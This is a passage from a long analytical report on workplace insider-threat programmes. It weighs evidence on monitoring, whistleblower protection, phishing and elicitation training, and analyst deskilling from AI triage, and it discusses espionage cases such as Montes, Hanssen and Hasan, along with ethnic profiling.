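A follow-up article, *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, argues more confidently that the evidence is convincing enough for organisations to adopt supportive practices now, as a complement to monitoring and rules. These practices may well be worth adopting for morale and retention, but nobody seems to have shown that they prevent theft. A trial would need roughly 235,000 employees in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the insider rate, assuming four insiders per 20,000 staff each year.

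A better argument for offering help is that it does little harm when it goes to the wrong person. The simulation assumed that 18% of staff are disgruntled and that 0.2% of those attack in a given year. The firm of 20,000 would then have 3,600 disgruntled employees, of whom about seven would attack. An investigator who treated all 3,600 as suspects would be wrong about nearly all of them, while a manager who offered them all help would waste some money but leave most of them no worse off. The firm can therefore offer help on much weaker evidence than it would need to question somebody.

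That argument fails if accepting help makes an employee look suspicious. Someone in debt has little reason to tell the people who can take away her access. Employers may also overestimate how much staff trust the help on offer. Lang cites surveys in which more than 70% of employers thought they supported their employees' mental health adequately, while 27% of employees agreed.

The FAA dealt with a similar problem by giving the reports to NASA. An employer can likewise run its help service outside the security team, or hire an outside provider, and keep the records separate. The service should tell employees at the start which threats of serious harm it must pass on.

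Babie recommends something closer to the opposite for workplace concerns in general. HR would pass relevant ones to the insider-threat team every week or month, and the team would give priority to alerts about employees whose behaviour had caused concern. This would give analysts useful context, but if employees learned that asking for help or filing a grievance could raise the priority of alerts about them, many would stop doing it. It seems better to pass on only specific threats and serious misconduct, and to leave debts, illness and complaints with the people who handle them. The security team will then sometimes miss a useful warning.

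### Whether monitoring encourages rule-breaking

Employees who feel distrusted may behave worse, so monitoring could create some of the conduct it is meant to catch. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies that tested this. The first surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that monitored employees were more likely to admit to stealing equipment or deliberately working slowly. This could be because employers monitor workplaces where people already break rules.

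The second study was an experiment, so it avoids that problem. The researchers gave 200 employees a set of tasks, told half that they were under electronic surveillance, and gave everyone a chance to cheat. The monitored group cheated more. Thiel and colleagues think that monitoring makes people feel less responsible for their conduct. They also found that the effect was weaker among people who felt their employer treated them fairly.

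Pooled results suggest that the average effect of electronic monitoring is small. A meta-analysis of 70 samples by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) found a correlation of about 0.09 between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour at work, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation between people. The correlation between monitoring and performance was close to zero.

Monitoring can also reduce theft. Pierce, Snow and McAfee, in *Cleaning House* (2015), studied 392 US restaurants that introduced software to detect staff theft. Identifiable theft fell by about 22%, mostly because existing employees changed their behaviour. The restaurants didn't adopt the software at random, but they adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that didn't yet.

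The results are compatible if the effect of monitoring depends on its purpose. The restaurant software looked for particular kinds of theft, so staff had a clear reason to expect to be caught if they stole. Employees see software that records every keystroke and pause mainly as a sign that their manager distrusts them. Espionage and the theft of trade secrets are too rare for these studies to have measured, so the studies can't show how monitoring affects a determined insider.

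An insider-threat team can reduce the risk of resentment by monitoring access to sensitive material, telling staff in general terms what it records, and refusing to share the data for performance reviews. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* also suggests giving monitored employees more control over their own work, and pairing penalties with a confidential way to complain. Both suggestions are reasonable, but the article warns in its footnotes that giving people more freedom than their competence justifies can increase the risk.

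### Whistleblowers and leak hunts

An insider-threat report is about a person who may harm the organisation, while a whistleblower reports wrongdoing by the organisation or the people who run it. These reports need separate channels because an insider-threat team works for the leaders whom a whistleblower may be accusing.

Software often can't distinguish a whistleblower from a thief, because an employee gathering documents for a regulator may open and copy the same files in the same way as one gathering them for a competitor. In the Rippling dispute, the two companies disagree about whether the same man was a whistleblower or a spy.

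A search for the source of a leak, of the kind OpenAI reportedly runs with its own model, would also turn up employees who had opened the leaked files to prepare a lawful complaint. If investigators then read 300 people's messages to find one leaker, they may learn who has written to a lawyer or a regulator. Even if the company punishes nobody for that, other employees may decide that contacting a regulator is too risky.

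Contracts can have the same effect. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms.

Employers have good reasons to investigate leaks. They hold trade secrets, private information about staff and customers, and details of security flaws that attackers could use. In an AI company, a leak of model weights would be almost impossible to reverse. An employee who leaks may have seen only part of the evidence behind a decision, and a regulator can check a complaint without publishing the secrets in it. If a company never investigated leaks, a thief could easily claim a noble motive.

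To balance these interests, US law mostly protects disclosures to the authorities but not to the press. No single federal law covers every private-sector whistleblower. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Securities and Exchange Commission bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. California has a general law protecting employees who tell the government or certain people at work about what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law.

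AI staff may worry about a danger that breaks no law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly covers such cases. It protects certain employees of frontier developers (the companies that train the largest models) when they report company activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also protects reports that the company has broken SB 53. Employees can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate.

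The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a danger outside her own work may have to rely on the general law. The protection also does not cover going to a journalist.

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and to update the person who made a report on the investigation at least once a month, which is more feedback than many employees get after reporting a colleague. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone a report accuses.

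A company can hunt for leaks without undermining these rights. Before a search begins, a lawyer outside the insider-threat team should approve a written scope that names the leaked document and the records investigators may open. The scope should exclude messages to regulators, lawyers and the whistleblowing channel, and investigators should never try to identify an anonymous internal reporter. If they come across a lawful disclosure, they should pass it to that lawyer and leave it out of the case file. The company should also give staff a plain list of the disclosures it will not punish, because an employee deciding whether to call a regulator can't see the limits on a search.

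## Training staff and analysts so that it lasts

Staff can report only what they recognise, and many employers try to teach them what to look for with a yearly set of slides. Analysts need training too, because they see few real cases. Training decay is the gradual loss of what staff or analysts learned in training.

### Slides and practice at MITRE

Caputo, Danley and Ratcliff compared slide-based training with practice in *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations*. An elicitation is a conversation designed to draw out sensitive information. One example is a flattering invitation to an all-expenses-paid conference abroad. Elicitations are harder to spot than most phishing because they look like ordinary professional networking.

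The researchers recruited 72 fellow MITRE employees and randomly divided them into two groups of 36. Everyone spent about 30 minutes reviewing the company's annual security slides and some extra slides on elicitation. One group had no further training, while the other practised for five weeks during normal work with four malicious emails, four harmless ones and a malicious text message. The researchers regularly told each person in the second group which messages they had judged correctly and explained the warning signs.

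Both groups then heard that the study was over. Starting two weeks later, the researchers sent 12 malicious and five harmless test messages over about a year. They gave no feedback and checked with the security office who had reported the messages.

| Share of people who reported | Slides only | Slides and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious messages, overall | 31.0% | 54.7% |
| Harmless messages, overall | 8.3% | 20.0% |
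| First malicious message, week 2 | 44.4% | 30.6% |
| Second malicious message, week 4 | 44.4% | 91.7% |
| Last malicious message, week 54 | 17.6% | 42.9% |

The practice group did worse than the slides-only group on the first test, with 11 reports compared with 16, though chance could explain a difference of that size. Two weeks later, 33 of the practice group's 36 members reported the second message. A quarter of the practice group reported the malicious text message, compared with none of the slides-only group, and only the practice group had practised on one.

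MITRE's *Evaluating Skills-Based Training for Employee Risk Recognition and Reporting of Malicious Elicitations* (2025) describes the result as a 25% improvement that lasted up to 12 months. The overall difference is about 24 percentage points, or 76% more reports of malicious messages.

How much the benefit faded is less clear. Each test used a different message, so the low rates in week 54 could mean that people had forgotten their training or that the message was hard to recognise. The gap between the groups is a better guide, and it averaged 34 points for emails sent in weeks 4 to 19 and 18 points from week 23 onwards. The drop suggests decay, but including the practice group's poor first test lowers the earlier average to 26 points. Caputo and colleagues found no clear trend over time. Some benefit probably survived the year, but its size is uncertain because the week 54 result comes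 from only 15 reports in one group and six in the other.

### The cost of more reports

Practice also more than doubled reports of harmless messages. Caputo and colleagues still conclude that it made people better at telling the two kinds apart, based on a standard measure called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

H is the share of malicious messages that a person reports, and FA is the share of harmless ones. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A person who can't tell the messages apart should score zero. The practice group averaged 1.39 and the slides-only group 1.02.

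However, the researchers first multiplied H by 0.706 and FA by 0.294, the shares of malicious and harmless messages in the test. Someone who reported messages at random would then score about 0.5 for reporting a fifth of them and about 0.7 for reporting half. People therefore score higher on the adjusted measure just for reporting more. Applying the usual formula to each group's overall rates gives 0.96 with practice and 0.89 without. This check is rough, because group rates can hide differences between people and the test had only five harmless messages. But it suggests that practice mostly made people more willing to report anything odd.

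That can still be useful when people report too little. Suppose 1,000 employees each receive one malicious message and 20 harmless networking messages in a year, and report them at the rates in the experiment.

| | Slides only | Slides and practice |
|---|---|---|
| True reports | 310 | 547 |
| False reports | 1,660 | 4,000 |
| Precision | 16% | 12% |

Practice adds 237 true reports and 2,340 false ones, about ten false reports for each true one. The paper's text gives slightly different rates for harmless messages, 18.2% and 8.5%, which would lower the ratio to about eight to one. Both ratios depend heavily on the last harmless message, which 48.6% of the practice group reported. The researchers sent it in week 22, so nobody knows whether the extra false reports continued for the rest of the year.

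Caputo and colleagues consider a false report the least serious error. That is reasonable for reports about messages, since the 2,577 extra reports would take about 215 hours a year to check if each took five minutes. The same view would be a poor argument for accepting ten more false reports about coworkers.

When a recruiter sends many people the same message, one report is enough, as with phishing emails. The extra true reports from practice therefore matter most when a recruiter writes to only one employee. In that case, practice raises the chance of a report from 31% to 55%. An employer could reserve practice for people whom outsiders are likely to approach individually, such as those with access to the most valuable files. At these rates, giving practice to everyone in the firm of 20,000 would add nearly 47,000 false reports a year.

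### Evidence that training does little or fades

A much larger trial found almost no benefit from a common kind of phishing training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The organisation randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. Staff who clicked on a link saw a page of advice or an interactive lesson if they were in a training group, and an error page if they were in the control group.

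The trained groups' failure rate was on average only 1.7 percentage points lower. The choice of email mattered far more, since about 2% of recipients clicked on a fake password notice and 31% on a fake notice of a change to the vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of staff clicked at least once.

Ho and colleagues also found no significant link between how recently someone had completed the yearly security course and whether they clicked. This gives little support for yearly courses, but it doesn't prove they are useless, because the study had no group that had never taken one. The comparison could miss a small lasting effect, or one that vanished within days.

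*An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020) measured decay more directly at a German state mapping office. Staff attended a tutorial of three to four hours, partly about phishing. Different groups of volunteers judged 20 email screenshots, half of them phishing, at different times. Average d′, calculated in the usual way, was 1.11 before the tutorial, 2.13 just after it and 1.60 four months later. At six and eight months, scores were no longer significantly better than before the tutorial.

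This suggests that a yearly interval is too long, though the six-month group, with only 37 people, was too small to show that they had forgotten everything. In *Phishing awareness and education*, Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues tried to narrow down when a reminder is needed, and found that staff still had a significant advantage at five months.

Reinheimer and colleagues gave some staff a reminder after six months, then tested them again six months later. People reminded by video or interactive examples still scored well above the original level, at 1.77 and 1.96 respectively. The researchers recommend those two formats over text, but people given a full text reminder scored 1.93. Each of these groups had 17 people or fewer, so the format may matter less than getting a reminder at all.

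Results were more favourable in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), which followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies through a year of repeated tests and training. Unsafe actions fell from 8.5% to 4.2% within six months. But the study had no untrained group for comparison, so an easier set of emails could also explain the fall. In San Diego, the click rate varied widely from one email to another.

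The study also reports that people who failed a test and completed the follow-up training were 70% less likely to repeat unsafe actions. Some improvement would happen even without training. If everyone had the same 8.5% chance of failing each test, more than nine in ten of those who failed one would pass the next. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) warns that employees often receive training because they clicked on something, so a simple comparison of trained and untrained staff mixes the effect of the training with the habits that led to the training.

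### Why the results differ

The three main studies asked people to do different things.

| Place | Training | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE | Slides, then nine practice messages with personal feedback | Reports of unexpected messages at work |
| UC San Diego Health | A page or lesson after each click | Clicks on unexpected emails at work |
| German mapping office | A tutorial of three to four hours | Judgements of screenshots in a survey |

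Feedback is probably one of the most important differences. Everyone in MITRE's practice group learned how they had done, including on messages they had judged correctly. In San Diego, only people who clicked saw the training, and they were about a tenth of staff in a typical round. They closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of cases, depending on the type of training, so many employees there received hardly any training.

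People who completed an interactive lesson in San Diego were later 19% less likely to click than people who had been offered one but hadn't finished it. People who completed a static page showed no such reduction. That fits the idea that active practice helps, but people who finish lessons may be more careful to begin with.

MITRE recruited volunteers by advertising for people who had public-facing jobs or were active networkers, and about three-quarters of those who joined held security clearances. They may have cared more about the subject than hospital staff did. The practice group had also seen nine of the researchers' messages and may have learned to recognise their style. Caputo and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, in which a second group spends the same time reading the messages and feedback without practising.

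The outcomes also measure different things. Someone who ignores a suspicious email passes a click test but fails a reporting test. Participants in the German survey knew they were looking for phishing, so their scores show how well they could spot it when paying attention, which may be better than they would do when busy at work.

In an earlier trial, Caputo and other colleagues tested static training shown after a click and found no significant benefit over three rounds, according to Ho and colleagues. That result slightly strengthens the case for practice, because a researcher who has published a null result on one method is less likely to be promoting training of every kind.

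None of these studies tested reports about a colleague. Practice might teach employees which acts to report and whom to call, but it won't make them less loyal to a friend. Written cases are safer for this training than staged misconduct, which could leave a real employee under suspicion. A team could discuss a case like Marta's before learning why her colleague photographed his screen. Only some of the cases should have innocent explanations, or staff will learn to give the same answer every time.

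### How analysts gain and lose skill

Experience alone teaches analysts little, because real cases are rare and missed ones are seldom discovered. AI triage could make this worse. Analysts learn what normal work looks like partly by closing routine alerts, such as when an engineer moves to a new laptop. If software closes these alerts, a new analyst sees mostly difficult ones and has less to compare them with. An experienced analyst may slowly lose the habit of searching the logs herself.

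The evidence on skill loss used here comes from medicine, so applying it to security takes some guesswork. In colonoscopy, software can mark possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study of doctors' unassisted examinations before and after they began using such software routinely. The share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez treats this as only a warning sign, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes, such as a different mix of patients.

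A more recent trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
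|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. The trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed.

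AI may even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors trained with AI later performed better than those trained conventionally. But the study used past records from only six doctors.

Together, these studies don't show that using AI usually makes people less skilled, but they are reassuring mainly about AI that works alongside a person. Doctors using AI still examine every patient, whereas analysts never look at alerts that software has closed. Doctors also see growths often enough to get regular practice, which insider-threat analysts lack even without AI.

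Analysts can practise on old cases with known outcomes. A trainer could present Linwei Ding's file as it stood on 8 December 2023, with his name removed, and ask whether to close it. The analyst would write down her decision and what she would check next, and only then learn about the tip and the earlier uploads. The practice set also needs files that looked just as suspicious but had a confirmed innocent explanation, so that analysts don't learn to disbelieve everyone.

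Practice sets need far more real cases than the live queue, but this could lead analysts to expect insiders everywhere. MITRE's results are a reason to watch for this, because practice increased false reports as well as true ones. The trainer should score both missed cases and false reports, and remind analysts how rare real cases are before they return to live work.

### A yearly schedule

This schedule would suit the firm of 20,000. The intervals come from the studies where possible, but nobody has tested the whole programme.

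| When | Who | Activity | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | All staff | 30 minutes on what to report and where | Weak alone, but the MITRE practice built on it |
| Months 1 and 2 | About 1,000 likely targets | Nine practice messages, with feedback to everyone | One small randomised experiment |
| Month 6 | All staff | An eight-minute video or interactive reminder | One field study, on phishing screenshots |
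| Months 4 and 10 | All teams | Discussion of two written cases about colleagues | Judgement |
| Every week | Analysts | An hour of past or invented cases, with answers | Some laboratory support; the amount is judgement |
| Every week | Analysts | Ten alerts investigated without AI | Judgement, given the mixed medical evidence |
| Every three months | Analysts | A scored set of cases without AI | Judgement |

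Caputo and colleagues recommend repeating the practice every year. That is sensible, but they tested only one round, and a second might add less because people would already know what to expect. If false reports rise too much, the employer should first add more harmless messages to the practice and explain why they are harmless, because telling people to report less could undo the benefit.

New employees should do the first course and any practice when they join. Longer-serving staff should not be exempt, because those in the MITRE experiment tended to report fewer malicious messages.

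The alerts that analysts review without AI should come from the ordinary queue, including some that the AI would have closed. With ten alerts a day, this means about one day's work a week, which is manageable for the firm. If an analyst's scores without AI fall over two or three quarters, she can do more of the work by hand for a while. One poor score means little, because a set of 20 cases is too small to distinguish a loss of skill from bad luck.

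Practice messages are deceptive, so the employer should tell staff in advance that it will send them, without giving dates. UC San Diego Health assured its staff that their results would not affect their employment. An insider-threat team should make the same promise and keep the results out of its case files, because failing to spot a fake recruiter shows that an employee needs practice and isn't evidence about his loyalty.

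## Getting managers, HR and lawyers to act fairly

Training can uncover more concerns, but often an organisation already has the information it needs. It may be in a police record, a personnel file or a manager's memory, and the person who holds it hasn't passed it on. Once managers, HR and lawyers receive it, they have to decide what to do with it. They may leave a harmful insider in place or ruin the career of someone who did nothing wrong.

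### Warnings that go no further

PERSEREC measured how often events that staff must report fail to reach the US Defense Department's security system, which officials consult when they decide who keeps a clearance. In *Personnel Security Underreporting* (2019), Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues took such events from another government database and used Social Security numbers to find each person in the security system. They counted an event as reported if a security manager had filed an incident report about the person soon afterwards, in a relevant category such as criminal conduct.

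| Event already on record | Cases compared | Share with no matching security report |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged sexual assaults, 2014–17 | 9,523 | 82–92% |
| Army criminal investigations, 2014–17 | 78,484 | 66–73% |
| Positive drug tests, 2016–17 | 64,918 | 91–98% |
| Arrests, October 2014 to September 2017 | 687 | 86–93% |

The higher figure in each range comes from the strictest match, usually a single category of report filed within a month. The lower figure allows any relevant category within six months, or up to two years for investigations, so it is the fairer estimate. The study gives 86% as the lower figure for both arrest warrants and protection orders, but this looks like a misprint, since the counts come to 94% and 90%.

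To avoid these failures, a commander or security manager only had to forward a fact that was already official, whereas a colleague has to notice something and decide whether it matters. The drug-testing programme sends each positive result to the person's commander within six days, and a central office passes on the arrests. Some commanders and managers may have wanted to protect a soldier they liked, but a better hotline or a lesson on warning signs would not have helped.

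The timing of the reports suggests another reason. Among 20,875 people discharged for drugs, 35% had a matching report in the six months before they left, but only 9% of positive drug tests led to a report within six months. Dickerhoof and colleagues suggest that commanders may wait for a wider pattern of trouble, or file a report to help justify a discharge they are already planning. A report filed for that purpose comes too late to help anyone assess the person's access.

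The matching could have missed some reports, for instance if a security manager chose an unexpected category or filed late. But late filing can't explain most of the gap for drug tests. Between the second and sixth months, security managers filed about 350 matching reports a month. If they had kept up that pace for another year, 84% of the tests would still have had no report.

The study has other limits. Nearly all the people in it were military personnel, and some of the allegations may have been false. Commanders may have dealt with some events themselves, or seen no point in a security report about someone who was about to leave. Dickerhoof and colleagues also couldn't tell whether any unreported event led to a security breach.

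They recommend exploring whether these records could be sent to the security system automatically. That makes sense for confirmed facts, but it would have given officials about 29,000 more positive drug tests to assess each year. It would also have put unproven allegations beside laboratory results. An employer could send confirmed events automatically and have a person review allegations before adding them to anyone's security file.

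### Why managers sit on what they know

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) collected failures from nuclear sites, intelligence agencies, armies, banks and other organisations. They first warn against the belief that serious insider problems happen only elsewhere ("not in my organization"). They think this belief is strongest where staff see themselves as a carefully screened elite. Casinos and diamond mines expect some theft, whereas an intelligence agency that constantly praises its people's loyalty may take that loyalty for granted.

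They chose cases that went wrong, so their examples can't show how often this belief does harm. They also cite a study in which 97% of people who sabotaged their employer's computers had worried a supervisor or coworker beforehand. That study can't show it either, because it covers only saboteurs.

Even managers who accept that the risk is real may think someone else is responsible for it. If HR knows about a grievance and IT knows about unusual downloads, each can assume that the other is dealing with the employee. The work may also have no budget. In the US military, the security manager's job is sometimes an extra duty for someone with another full-time role. Dickerhoof and colleagues suggest considering whether it should be a main job.

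Doubts about the law encourage silence too. A lawyer can more easily imagine an employee suing over a disclosure than anyone suing over a warning that nobody sent. The nurse Charles Cullen moved between hospitals in New Jersey and Pennsylvania for years, while several employers who had suspicions told the next one little. He later pleaded guilty to 29 murders. New Jersey then required healthcare employers to share certain information about staff and protected them from liability when they did so in good faith. An organisation can reduce this doubt more simply by having its lawyers write down in advance what HR, IT and security may tell one another, because a lawyer who is first asked during a live case will usually find it safest to say no.

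Managers also have personal reasons to wait. After a report about a valued employee, the manager loses a good worker and faces the question of why he didn't act sooner. If the report prevents harm, nobody will thank him, because the harm never happened.

### Nidal Hasan at Fort Hood

On 5 November 2009 Major Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. A military court convicted him of murder in 2013 and sentenced him to death. For years before the attack he had told colleagues and supervisors about his violent beliefs. Bunn and Sagan's account draws on a Senate committee's investigation and work by the political scientist Amy Zegart.

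| Who knew | What they could have done | Why they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Officers at Walter Reed, his previous hospital, who heard him justify suicide bombing and saw him do his job badly | Started proceedings to remove him, or written honest evaluations | Removal was slow, the army needed psychiatrists, and he was about to move. Some feared seeming to discriminate against a Muslim |
| An FBI-led task force in San Diego, which had his emails with a suspected terrorist, reportedly Anwar al-Awlaki | Pressed for a fuller investigation and kept watching the emails | Washington had jurisdiction, and San Diego thought Washington was watching |
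| A similar task force in Washington, which had the same emails and his evaluations | Interviewed him or his colleagues, or told his superiors | The evaluations were positive, the emails looked like research, and Washington thought San Diego was watching |

Hasan's good evaluations did the most damage. Officers at Walter Reed wrote them partly to avoid trouble, and the Washington task force then used them as evidence that he was harmless. The army had a phrase, "packaged for export", for giving a poor performer good evaluations so that another command would take him. The hospital kept more detailed local files, but the task force never looked at them, and the army routinely destroyed such files when somebody moved.

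Hasan's supervisors could have given him a bad evaluation without predicting a shooting, because an officer who does his job badly should get one whatever he believes. An honest evaluation would probably have made the Washington task force look harder at him. A supervisor who worries about seeming biased can more easily defend a record of what Hasan did at work and what he said about violence if it leaves out his religion.

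### Ana Montes at the Defense Intelligence Agency

Ana Montes, a leading analyst on Cuba at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than sixteen years. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) describes how a coworker reported her in April 1996.

Two months earlier, Cuban jets had shot down two small planes flown by an exile group, Brothers to the Rescue, and killed four people. Montes had arranged a meeting, held the day before the attack, between US officials and representatives of a think tank that had just taken a delegation to Cuba. About a day after the attack, someone from the think tank told the press that the US government shared the blame. The coworker also knew that Montes opposed US policy on Cuba, and he had heard that she took a phone call during the crisis,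 became agitated and left work early. He suspected that Cuban intelligence had staged the events with her help to influence American opinion.

An agency investigator interviewed Montes that November, seven months after the report. She at first took it for a routine clearance review, and relaxed when she realised it concerned the planes. Her answers were satisfactory, other officials confirmed her account of the meeting, and the investigator could not substantiate the allegation. By March 1997 the agency had finished the routine review without noting any concern, and in May she gained access to another sensitive programme.

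It is hard to criticise the investigator for not finding her guilty. An unpopular opinion about foreign policy is not evidence of spying, and the rest of the case against her was mostly coincidence and hearsay. But his inquiry was weak because he tested only one theory, about one week in February. When that theory failed, the agency treated the matter as settled, much as Google did when Linwei Ding answered its question about a new job. The agency also had no standard procedures, so the investigator had no guidance on what else to check.

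Meanwhile, the FBI had information that would have made the coworker's report far more serious. By 1998 it was looking for a Cuban agent inside US intelligence, but the early judgement was that the agent probably worked at the CIA. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found at least 11 cases in which management indifference delayed information sharing. It also found rivalry and personal bitterness between agencies. The Pentagon's first liaison officer at FBI headquarters recalled that his department didn't want him to press for information in case the FBI threw him out of the room.

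Investigators connected the coworker's report to the FBI's search partly by luck. Scott Carmichael, the investigator who had interviewed Montes in 1996, wrote in his book *True Believer* that he heard about the search in 2000 and thought of her. The FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001, almost five and a half years after the coworker's report. That report was too weak to justify punishing her, but it became valuable once someone could compare it with other evidence.

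### The FBI investigates the wrong man

Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI agent, spied for Moscow during three periods between 1979 and 2001. He betrayed dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were executed. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) reports that his colleagues repeatedly saw him break security rules. Some quietly tried to limit what he could see because they knew he couldn't keep secrets. One supervisor who learned that Hanssen had disclosed sensitive information to a Soviet defector made no record of it.

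Hanssen once broke into colleagues' computers, grew nervous and told managers that he had found a security flaw. They believed him. Later, FBI technicians caught him installing software to break passwords, and he said he was trying to connect a colour printer. Nothing about that incident went into his personnel or security file. The FBI did give him a letter of censure and a five-day suspension for a physical altercation with a female employee. After he failed as a manager, the FBI found him a job at the State Department, where he went six years without a performance evaluation.

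While it overlooked Hanssen, the FBI spent years investigating a CIA officer, whom published accounts identify as Brian Kelley. The inspector general concluded that the bureau had been after "the wrong suspect at the wrong agency" from the start. Police1 reported that the FBI focused almost exclusively on the CIA officer and recommended prosecuting him for espionage. CBS News' *FBI's Blind Eye Aided Spy* reported that the bureau was reluctant to consider that the spy might be one of its own.

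Kelley matched part of what the FBI believed about the mole, but other people would have too. Suppose that 1,000 CIA officers had access to the betrayed secrets, and that a profile fits the mole and 1% of innocent officers. About ten innocent officers match it, so any one match has a 1 in 11 chance of being the mole. That assumes the mole is at the CIA, and if there is a one in three chance that he works elsewhere, the figure falls to 6%. Gathering more details about Kelley could not correct a wrong assumption about where the mole worked.

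Later evidence should have counted in Kelley's favour. According to published accounts, the FBI sent a stranger to his door to warn him that he was about to be arrested and to offer him an escape plan. Kelley reported the visit the next day. He also passed a polygraph (lie-detector) test. Investigators took all this as a sign of how skilled a spy he was. Yet when Montes passed a polygraph in 1994, her agency went on trusting her. Investigators learn nothing from a polygraph if they treat a pass as a sign of either innocence or cunning, depending on what they already believe.

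In August 1999 the FBI confronted Kelley, and the CIA put him on leave for more than a year. Hanssen resumed spying that same year. In late 2000 the FBI obtained information that identified Hanssen, and agents arrested him three months later. According to the Justice Department's review, as quoted by the Pentagon's inspector general, the FBI had "lost a measure of objectivity" about its suspect, Kelley. The CIA couldn't act as a counterweight because it wasn't an equal partner in the investigation.

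The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) followed up on 21 recommendations from the Hanssen review. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI called vulnerable to spying* (2007) reported that the FBI had taken several steps to improve its internal security but remained vulnerable to spies in its ranks.

### Suspicion by ancestry

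In July 2021, staff working for Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, published an investigation of the Investigations and Threat Management Service, an internal security unit at the US Commerce Department. They found that the unit had opened cases on employees without adequate grounds, searched offices covertly at night and left many cases unresolved. It had also singled out employees of Chinese descent, partly by running searches on ethnic surnames. One party's staff wrote the report and relied heavily on whistleblowers, but the department closed the unit that year because of its own review.

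Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service, was one of the people the unit investigated. After meeting a former classmate who had become a senior official in China, she asked an official at another US agency for information about dams, and that official reported her. Agents arrested Chen in 2014. Prosecutors dropped all charges the following year, but the department still fired her. An administrative judge later called her the victim of "gross injustice", and in 2022 the government agreed to pay her about $1.8 million. The colleague who reported her may have acted in good faith, so the failure lay mostly with the people who decided what to do with the report.

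Bunn and Sagan mention the better-known case of Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos. The government indicted him over classified nuclear weapons designs but never proved in court that he meant to share them with China, and the judge apologised for his treatment. Lee's case is less clear than Chen's because he had mishandled classified material, though that is very different from spying.

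Court records give some evidence of a pattern, which individual cases can't. Andrew Kim, a lawyer, studied a sample of people charged under the US Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015 and inferred their ethnicity from their names. About 22% of those with Asian names were never convicted of spying or another serious crime, compared with about 11% of those with Western names. This suggests that prosecutors charged people with Asian names on weaker evidence, but the two groups' cases may have differed in other ways, and names are a rough guide to ancestry. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for employers' insider-threat teams.

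Wrongful suspicion also affects people who are never investigated. Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities, and roughly seven in ten said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers. Scientists with the strongest feelings may have been more likely to respond. Even so, an employee who thinks her surname makes her a suspect has little reason to tell security that a foreign recruiter has contacted her.

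The usual defence of paying attention to ancestry is that foreign services do it too. That is a good reason to warn the employees they target and give them practice with fake recruiters, but a poor reason to investigate them. The Pentagon's inspector general noted that Cuban intelligence targeted women and Hispanic men, which fits Montes, whose family came from Puerto Rico, but also about half of any ordinary workforce. A narrower group wouldn't help much. Suppose 2,000 of the firm's 20,000 employees share a background that a foreign service likes to target, and two of the four harmful insiders are among them. Anyone in the group then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a harmful insider, five times the firm's average. But 1,998 of the 2,000 are innocent, and a team that watched only this group would miss the other two insiders.

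Bunn and Sagan give a harder example. In 1984, after Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. She refused because she did not want to exclude one community, and two Sikh guards killed her that October. Bunn and Sagan count her refusal as a mistake, but the move would have cast suspicion on every Sikh guard because of his religion. Closer checks on everyone who carried a gun near her might have reduced the danger without singling out Sikhs, though nobody can know whether they would have saved her.

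### Procedures that guard against both errors

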